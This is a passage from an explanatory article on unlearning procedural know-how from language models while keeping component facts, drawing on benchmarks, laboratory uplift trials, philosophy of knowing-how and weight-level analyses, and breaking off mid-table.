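# Removing procedural know-how from language models while keeping the component facts

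## Unlearning, and why procedures matter for misuse

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers first pursued it to honour requests to delete personal data. More recently, they have applied it to large language models to try to remove knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.

A language model consists of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. They determine how the model turns a stretch of text into a probability for every fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, so that the fragment that really came next would have been a little more probable. Everything the model learns to do, from spelling to multiplying two-digit numbers, is stored in those weights,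 and no index shows which of them hold what. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the trained weights and uses a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, for example, or write in a house style. Many unlearning methods are also fine-tuning, but they aim to remove something the model has learned.

Nobody can find and delete a piece of information in a model's weights the way an administrator can delete a customer's record from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Researchers therefore work with examples, using a forget set for what the model should lose and a retain set for what it should keep. A typical method trains on both, pushing the model away from its former answers on the forget set while keeping its behaviour steady on the retain set. To judge the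 result, researchers would like to compare the model with an oracle model, which is trained in the same way but never shown the material to be forgotten. The closer the unlearned model comes to the oracle, the better the method has worked. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is often called the "gold standard", but it often costs too much for today's largest models.

### Privacy and safety

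The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers think this right also covers models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute that. On this reading, the scope of unlearning is well defined. A person asks a company to delete certain records, the company identifies them (not always easily), and the unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on them. The company may have met the request even if the model can still be used to infer something about that person from other people's data.

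Safety is different, because the developer wants the model to be unable to help with something, wherever the ability came from. Deleting data does not guarantee that. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of which showed the character, and the generator could still draw a recognisable Mickey.

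The same problem is worse for dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, yet hardly anyone would want a model that knew no high-school chemistry. The ability comes from many individually harmless texts, so there is no list of documents to delete. The oracle is also hard to specify, because someone has to decide which texts it should never have seen. A forget set here can only be a sample of the target, and a method that works perfectly on the sample may still miss much of the underlying ability.

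### The WMDP benchmark

Research on unlearning for safety needed a public test of dangerous knowledge, but such a test could easily spread that knowledge. The best-known test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

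The benchmark has "proxy" in its name because the question writers avoided the most hazardous knowledge and asked about things close to it: precursors that a person would have to learn first, neighbouring topics, and components of a larger whole. They also filtered out sensitive material and anything under US export controls. This approach assumes that a model which loses the proxies will lose the dangerous knowledge too. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's web summary of the project, provides some direct support for this assumption. It reports that unlearning aimed at the public material also worked on a private set of questions that the experts had judged too hazardous to release.

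A harmful project needs several components, so Li and colleagues expect that removing knowledge of those components will reduce the hazard. Because some components have legitimate uses, they wrote questions mainly about those that help an attacker. They concede that this distinction is hard to maintain, especially in cybersecurity, where unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose giving approved professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one, which limits the damage but doesn't make the unlearning more precise.

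Li and colleagues draw a conclusion only from low multiple-choice scores. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with misuse. A model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to put what it knows together in the right sequence. Similarly, someone can answer every question about yeast, gluten and oven temperatures and still fail to bake a loaf, because baking also requires doing things in order and noticing when the dough is not ready. The test covers component facts, which are single pieces of knowledge that also have other uses. It does not cover the procedure, which consists of the ordered steps and the conditions that decide which step comes next.

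A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks, at least for a model that has gone through unlearning. Bogen and colleagues note that the test format leaves out open-ended conversation, where a user can supply the missing information and the model can reason from it.

The more recent *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether AI agents can choose the next experiment in a research project. It uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, and gives agents the evidence available at the time but not the laboratory's decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks and one run per task. The criteria also follow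 what one laboratory did, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that a model can know the relevant facts and fail to choose the right next step.

### Knowledge as single facts

Most unlearning research has not dealt with the steps of a procedure. The field grew out of deletion requests, and Li and colleagues describe the earlier methods as mostly erasing specific samples or facts. Later methods targeted broader knowledge, such as the concept of gender or the contents of a fictional universe, but are still usually tested on whether the model can produce certain answers.

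In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) object that existing unlearning methods work sentence by sentence, while the person asking for deletion usually wants a whole topic removed. They write knowledge as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts), and define a concept as the set of all triplets in which the target's name is the subject or object. For any prompt, the prompt and the unlearned model's answer together must not contain a triplet from that set unless the prompt alone already contained it.

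Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two narrower tests. In one, they describe Harry Potter without naming him and see whether the model supplies the name. In the other, they give the name and a relation and see whether the model completes the fact. They ran both tests on facts about real people and on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented people.

They explicitly restrict "concept" to knowledge in triplet form and leave procedural knowledge for future work. Including it would take more than a longer list of triplets. For a method of baking bread, the triplets would include facts such as (yeast, produces, carbon dioxide). If the definition forbids that triplet, the model loses a harmless fact that a biology student needs. If the definition allows it, and allows all the others for the same reason, the model keeps everything it had before. The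 order of the steps and the rule for what to do when the dough has not risen are what make it a method, and a set of facts about a named concept has no obvious place for either.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

This gap in the research matters more if information and practical ability differ. The best public evidence that they do comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups first received four hours of training in using such models.

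The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks.

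Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The secondary results favored the model group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps as well, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

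The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish. Too few people finished to support a much stronger conclusion. The trial's designers had assumed that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers' summary, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

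The effect is large when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The two studies used many of the same models, so better models are unlikely to explain the difference, though the participants and scoring also differed.

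A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that people in the laboratory trial who worked with a model often failed because the model was wrong. A lack of tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up with their hands and eyes, may also have contributed, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. It began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who got that far, the original coding counted 56 as choosing correctly. Based on what participants used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, but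 a good part of the shortfall arose before the task required any hands-on skill.

The result may not carry over to newer models, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a worst-case estimate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by a researcher who helped run the trial. The researcher treats the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and would like to see such trials about twice a year, since four new frontier models came out while this one was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, internal studies by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory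 tasks. Only another trial can show how much the numbers have changed, but the 2025 null result is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

Unlearning cannot change a person's hands-on skill, but it might remove a model's ability to work out which method suits which materials and what to do when a step fails. Newer models have improved at this. The goal under study is therefore to remove the procedure while keeping the component facts, rather than to erase the whole subject. For example, a model could no longer guide anyone through making puff pastry, but it could still explain why butter melts, what gluten does and how hot an oven should be.

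## What a procedure is, and what removing one would mean

To remove a procedure and keep its facts, a researcher has to know where one ends and the other begins. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, a study of fine-tuning, offer an exact definition. They write a procedure as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows:

F = (N, E, n₀, T)

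N is the set of nodes, one for each step. E is the set of edges. Each edge leads from one step to another and may have a condition that must hold before anyone takes it. The procedure starts at the node n₀ and may end at any node in the set T. Because Dennis and colleagues study customer-service conversations, their nodes also record who speaks and a template for what to say, which a recipe or a calculation doesn't need.

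Booking a hotel is a small example of a procedure. The agent starts by asking where and when the customer wants to travel. If the customer leaves out the dates, an edge leads back to the same question. Once the agent has both answers, the next edge leads to a list of hotels. If the customer likes one, the agent takes payment. If not, the agent asks what was wrong and offers another list. The procedure has three end states: the customer has a booking, the customer has given up, or the payment has failed and the agent has passed the case to a colleague.

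Each conversation follows a single path through the graph, and even a small graph allows many paths. The travel-booking procedure that Dennis and colleagues use has 14 nodes and 86 possible paths, not counting loops. Their insurance procedure has 55 nodes and 2,381 paths. So here too, a forget set made from transcripts contains only a sample of the possible paths.

The definition also distinguishes finishing a procedure from finishing it correctly. An agent that takes payment without asking for dates reaches an end state, but by an edge that is not in the graph. Some of the models that Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned brought at least 95% of travel conversations to an end, but often skipped decision points or missed required information.

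The graph leaves out memory. The agent needs the customer's dates again at the payment step, but no node or edge holds them.

A procedure in this sense is easily confused with a fact, a concept, a skill or a capability. A fact is a single true statement, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal". A concept is an idea that covers many cases, such as a refundable booking. A skill is a person's or system's ability to carry out a kind of task on new cases, whereas a procedure can exist in a manual that nobody has opened. An agent that loses one booking procedure may keep the skill if it has another procedure that works just as well. Capability is the broadest term and covers anything a system can get done, including with a calculator or a web search.

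### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long argued about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing facts. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that it is not. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another fact about when to use each maxim would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that too.

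Ryle makes the same point with a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. However many statements the teacher adds, the pupil still has to make the inference. Ryle concludes that "knowing a rule is knowing how," and people show that they know a rule by acting on it, whether or not they can quote it.

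Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. One of their main arguments comes from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers a question, and "knows how to swim" seems to have the same structure. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, summarises their account: Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, "under a practical mode of presentation", that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one.

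That last condition is meant to answer an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows this fact but might still drown. Defenders of the view reply that the pupil knows it by observation and not yet in a practical way. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that knowing a fact "in a practical way" is just know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain this practical way of knowing by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a machine can already perform and combines them.

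The fact-based view also has an answer to the pupil's endless list of statements. People often act on a fact without a separate act of applying it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) therefore holds that knowledge of a fact can be directly involved in action, not only contemplated.

Both views allow a model to lose a procedure and keep the component facts. If Ryle is right, such a model would resemble the poor chess player. No list of facts makes up the procedure, so deleting facts is the wrong way to remove it, and a tester has to watch what the model does. If Stanley and Williamson are right, there is a fact to delete, roughly "this is a way for me to do it", but it is separate from the facts about yeast or place value. The model might lose the practical form of that fact and still be able to state it, like the pupil at the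 poolside.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Some early defenders of the fact-based view described a pianist who loses her arms and can no longer play, but still knows how. Their opponents can agree, since they can say she keeps a general ability and has lost only the means of using it. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to refuse may fail the test but still know how to do the task.

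None of this settles how a brain or a model stores knowledge. Psychologists often cite H.M., a patient who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, but who improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. His case suggests that people store skills and facts separately, but he still needed facts to use the skill because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone had to tell him what the task was each time before he could do it. To find out how a language model stores skills and facts, researchers have to examine its weights.

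### A worked example: 23 × 14

To multiply 23 by 14 on paper, a pupil starts with the 4. Four times 3 is 12, so the pupil writes 2 in the ones column and carries 1. Four times 2 is 8, and the carried 1 makes 9, so the first row reads 92. The 1 in 14 stands for ten, so the pupil begins the second row with a 0 in the ones column. One times 3 is 3 and one times 2 is 2, so the second row reads 230. The pupil then adds the two rows, carrying 1 because 9 plus 3 is 12, and gets 322.

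The component facts are the single-digit products, the single-digit sums and place value, which is the rule that a digit's value depends on its column. The pupil uses all of them elsewhere, for example to count change or read a price.

The procedure adds order, carrying and alignment. A pupil who knows every multiplication fact can still make mistakes in these steps. If he forgets the 0 in the second row, he will add 92 and 23 and get 115. If he forgets to carry the 1 from 12, he will write 82 in the first row and end up with 312. Carrying is a conditional step in the graph, because the pupil does it only when a result has two digits. He also has to remember the carried 1, and the graph leaves out this kind of memory.

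Only some of the steps have to be done in a fixed order. The pupil could write the row for 10 before the row for 4, but has to work from right to left within each row, because each carry affects the next digit.

A correct answer to 23 × 14 does not show that someone used long multiplication. A person could add twenty 14s (280) and three 14s (42) to get 322, and a model may have seen the answer in its training text. A tester therefore needs to try many new numbers and preferably check the intermediate rows as well.

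### Hard cases

The line between procedure and fact is less clear in other cases. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the how-to site wikiHow, includes a method for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour. The cook measures a cup of flour, replaces two tablespoons of it with cornstarch and sifts the mixture five times. "The sifting comes last" is part of the procedure, but it also looks like a fact because it is true. A true statement is a component fact if it has uses outside the recipe, as "sifting mixes powders evenly" does. "In this recipe, the sifting comes last" has no such use, so it belongs to the procedure.

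Sometimes a step depends on one measured value. Suppose a baker takes a loaf out when its centre reaches about 95 °C and otherwise gives it five more minutes. The temperature is a component fact, since it also helps to explain when the inside of a loaf sets. The rule for using the reading to decide what to do next is part of the procedure. Deleting the number would stop the baker from following the procedure, but a student of food science would lose it too. The deletion would have poor selectivity, which is how well a method removes its target without damaging closely related knowledge.

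For some software commands, the facts and the procedure are hardly distinct. Rahmani and colleagues list two steps for finding out how long a Linux computer has been running: open the terminal, then type "uptime -p" and press Enter. For anyone who can type, the fact that this command shows the running time is nearly the whole method. The case fits Stanley and Williamson's view very well, and a developer could hardly remove the method while keeping the fact. The distinction is useful mainly when a procedure has several steps and a person who knows all the facts could still get the order or the conditions wrong.

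Researchers who build tutoring systems make these choices explicit with a notation called Task-Method-Knowledge models, which Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel (2026) use in *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning*. The task part records the goal and what counts as success or failure, the method part records the procedure, and the knowledge part records the concepts and facts the procedure relies on. For the loaf, the temperature would go under knowledge and the rule for using it under method.

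They used these models to generate 690 questions and answers on 23 topics from a university course. When the question generator relied mainly on the Task-Method-Knowledge model, 92.6% of the questions were usable, meaning that they made sense on their own and the model supported their answers. When it also drew freely on lecture transcripts, many questions seemed to need several steps of reasoning but depended on details from outside the model. A language model checked the questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a question can still seem to test a procedure when it actually tests something else.

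### Four abilities that tests can confuse

A model that "can do" long multiplication may have any of four abilities. It may be able to recite the steps, which requires only having learned text about them. Ryle's poor chess player, for example, can recite but do little else. The model may be able to carry out the steps on new numbers without a reminder, or to follow them when the user supplies them in the prompt. It may also be able to work out a method itself from what it knows about numbers.

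Models often fail to follow long procedures, even when the user supplies every step. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps. Each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two earlier values, and the model had to return the final value. The benchmark has 55,000 examples, with procedures of 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models' first answer was right 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95. Average accuracy also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

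The models often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure required, and they almost never corrected a wrong first answer. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, a model with 63% accuracy at 5 steps would have well under 1% at 95. Average accuracy fell much more slowly than that, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain models and certain kinds of arithmetic. Accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division, where some results had more than 190 digits. Some of the decline came from outputs with no readable answer.

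Panda and colleagues did not test branching procedures or commercial frontier models, so their results provide no evidence about conditional steps and little about the strongest models of late 2026. The results show that researchers need to test a model before unlearning as well as after, because a model that fails a 50-step task afterwards may never have been able to do it.

StepBench covers more of the four abilities. Rahmani and colleagues collected 6,885 everyday procedures in 81 categories and gave each model five tasks on the same material: choosing the last step from four options, choosing a missing step from four options, finding a step swapped in from another procedure, putting shuffled steps back in order, and writing the next step. In a separate test, the model writes a whole plan from the goal alone. A smaller language model grades the written answers and counts a plan as valid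 if it contains no error serious enough to stop the user from reaching the goal. The grader agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a sample of plans.

The scores below, in per cent, are for four of the 12 models:

| Model | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Order | Next step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
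| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |

Command A and Qwen3 14B write valid plans about equally often, but Qwen3 14B does no better than guessing when choosing a missing step. A researcher who tested for a procedure using only that task might conclude that Qwen3 14B had never learned it.

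Ordering was hard even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best score. It restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. That is still far better than chance, since nine steps have 362,880 possible orders. The scoring also counts only the reference order as correct, although some steps can be swapped without harm, such as working out the two rows in long multiplication.

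A model that writes a whole plan may be working it out, or it may be reciting a wikiHow article it saw in training. To check this, Rahmani and colleagues tested the models on 214 procedures published in 2026, which most of the models could not have seen. Compared with older procedures matched for topic and length, average scores hardly changed on the three tasks that involve choosing or finding a step. Scores fell by 8.3 points for ordering steps, 7.5 for writing the next step and 16.2 for writing a whole plan. Rahmani and colleagues think memorisation had limited influence, partly because the models' rankings stayed similar. That seems right for choosing and finding steps, but less so for whole plans, where partial recitation might produce a drop of about this size. The newer articles may also just be harder.

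### What "removed" can mean

The weakest claim a developer could make is that the model no longer recites the steps when asked. A model that refuses to discuss the topic meets this standard, but it might still guide a user through the same steps during a real task.

A stricter standard is that the model can no longer carry out the procedure on new cases, however the user words the request. A model that met this standard for long multiplication would keep the component facts but could not use the method to multiply 58 by 67. A tester can make the standard stricter still by giving the model hints or shuffled steps, since a model that cannot produce a procedure may still recognise it.

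These tests measure only behaviour. A model can fail all of them while its weights still hold much of what it needs, which is called suppression. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the ability, so regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. Researchers distinguish the two by relearning, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly the ability returns. Ideally, they compare this with how quickly an oracle model, which never learned the procedure, acquires it. If the unlearned model is much faster, the method probably only suppressed the ability.

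Hardly anyone would want a model to lose the ability to follow steps that a user supplies, because it would then be useless for much ordinary work. A model that has completely lost a procedure can therefore still help someone who already has the steps.

In the strongest sense, a procedure is removed only if the model cannot work it out again from the facts it has kept. Even an oracle model might not meet this standard. It may never have seen long multiplication, but if it knows that 14 is 10 plus 4, it can calculate 23 × 14 by multiplying 23 by 10 and by 4, then adding the results.

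## How language models store procedures

A developer can remove a procedure and keep its component facts only if the model stores the two at least partly separately. Researchers have looked for this separation by tracing a model's answers back to its training documents and by deleting parts of a trained model to see which abilities suffer. They have also taught models new procedures and measured how the weights changed, and tracked models' internal activity as they worked on problems.

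### Which documents shape an answer

A model that knows the height of Mount Everest has presumably seen it written down. It might have learned arithmetic the same way, by memorising many worked sums, or it might have learned a method from documents that use other numbers. To tell which, researchers need to know which training documents influenced a given answer.

The direct test is to delete one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers use an influence function, which estimates the result from the finished model:

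influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, x for the document, and f for the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term ∇L(x, θ) lists how much the loss on the document would change if each weight rose slightly. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on all the training text curves as the weights change. Multiplying by H⁻¹ limits the shift in the weights where the curve is sharp, since even a small shift there would worsen predictions on other text, and allows a larger one where the curve is nearly flat. The term ∇f(θ) then converts the shift into a change in the answer's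 probability. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens (the text fragments models read and write), by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Forty were factual, such as how high the tallest mountain is. The other 40 required simple mathematics. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also solved problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

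In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another question of the same kind, such as two questions about slopes. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions. Some of it came from how the models laid out their solutions. To check whether surface similarity explained the rest, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

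For each question, they also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even when they counted solutions whose steps were scattered over several documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of a step but ranked below the top 500.

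For the slope questions, the most influential documents often contained the method as a formula or a few lines of code. They appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Individual documents also usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general method from many documents that demonstrate it. This seems the most likely explanation, at least for these three simple tasks.

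Other explanations are possible. The 5 million documents were a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. The calculation also left out the influence of fine-tuning and covered only some of the weights. Each layer of these models has two main parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which then processes each position separately. Ruis and colleagues included only the MLP weights.

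Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Under the Influence*. They checked influence functions by retraining, using models small enough to train twice. They trained one model on the English Wikipedia and the other on the same text after removing the sentences that named both halves of a known fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one half.

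A good method should rank the deleted sentences near the top for the facts that only the first model had learned. The best method that Sindlinger and colleagues tried did this poorly, as only 26% of its ten highest-ranked sentences named both halves of the fact. With the approximation closest to the one Ruis and colleagues used, about two thirds of the top sentences named only one half. So the absence of an answer from the most influential documents is weak evidence that the model did not learn it from a document that stated it.

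The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, because they used the same method for both kinds of question. It would be an illusion only if the method were much worse at tracing arithmetic than facts. Sindlinger and colleagues also used far smaller models and trained each only once.

The retraining experiment shows that a model's factual knowledge can't be neatly traced to particular training sentences either. The first model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported well. The second model lost only 261 of them, even though filtering had left hardly any sentences that stated them in its training data. It may have guessed some facts from related ones, and the filter probably missed some unusual wordings.

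### Shared and narrow directions in the weights

A model could store methods and facts in the same weights even if it learns them from different documents. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for a division between the two in the weights (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

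They used the curvature of the loss, which also appears in influence functions. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If the loss climbs ever more steeply as the weights move slightly in a direction, that direction has high curvature and the model depends on it. If the loss hardly changes, the curvature is low.

A passage that a model has memorised word for word usually has a few directions of very high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them can stop the model from reproducing the passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature almost disappears when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that many texts share stay curved. Low average curvature should therefore mark the parts of the weights that matter for only a few inputs.

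To estimate this average, Merullo and colleagues used Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC. (Ruis and colleagues used a refined version of it to approximate H.) For one table of weights, or matrix, W, the method works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each position, record the numbers a that enter W, and the gradients g, which show how the loss would respond to changes in the numbers that leave W.
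2. Average the products aaᵀ into a matrix A and the products ggᵀ into a matrix G. A describes which patterns commonly enter W, and G describes which outgoing patterns affect the loss.
3. Split A into independent patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Split G in the same way into patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the two matrices.
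4. Pair every outgoing pattern uᵢ with every incoming pattern vⱼ. Each pair forms one component of W, and its estimated curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ.
5. Rewrite W as a weighted sum of these components. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60% of the curvature, a researcher would keep the component with a curvature of 12 and delete the other three, so the edit can remove most of the components while keeping most of the curvature.

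Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two MLP matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available model. They then compared its scores with those of the unedited model:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
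| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find a fact in a text and draw logical conclusions, but it was worse at recalling facts, especially rare ones. Its score for naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while its scores for some of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

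The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, while logic survived. If facts were stored in low-curvature directions and procedures in high-curvature ones, arithmetic should have survived too. In one word problem, the edited model kept the original model's plan but made an addition error. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

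Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums as if they were facts, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that few other tasks use. On the first explanation, the edit damaged component facts but left the procedure intact. On the second, it damaged addition, a smaller procedure inside a larger one. The wrong total is consistent with both explanations, and a model may not divide arithmetic into facts and rules as a pupil does.

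Curvature therefore seems to separate what a model uses widely from what it uses rarely, which differs from separating procedures from facts. An everyday method might share its directions with many other tasks, while an obscure laboratory routine might depend on directions as narrow as those for a little-known chief executive. Merullo and colleagues did not test any such routine. They chose the layers because editing them suppressed memorised passages, and they do not claim that the edit removes knowledge permanently.

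### Teaching a model a workflow

Researchers can also teach a model a new procedure and see what changes. Dennis and colleagues, who define a procedure as a graph, did this with customer-service workflows. They wanted to find out whether low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, can teach a procedure.

Take a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which holds about 4.2 million weights. Full fine-tuning may change every one of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns an addition to it:

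new W = W + BA

B has 2,048 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 2,048 columns, where r is the rank. With r = 16, the two matrices together have 65,536 numbers to train, less than 2% of the original. However, BA can combine only 16 independent patterns of change, while full fine-tuning can combine up to 2,048. LoRA often works as well as full fine-tuning for teaching a model to follow instructions or adopt a style, which suggests that such changes need few patterns.

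Dennis and colleagues taught models three workflows: booking travel, solving problems with the video-call program Zoom, and handling insurance claims. The Zoom workflow has 14 steps and 60 possible paths, and is about as complex as the travel workflow and much smaller than the insurance one. They sampled paths through each workflow's graph and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a conversation for each path. The training data included only these conversations, not the graphs. For travel, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on 1,912 conversations. For the other two workflows, they used a model with 8 billion weights, with 6,264 conversations for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance.

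Each trained model then served 200 simulated customers, and a language model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. The "task success" grade measured whether the agent followed the procedure correctly to a suitable end. The table also gives the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up most of the change from full fine-tuning:

| Workflow | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning | Mean effective rank |
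|---|---|---|---|---|
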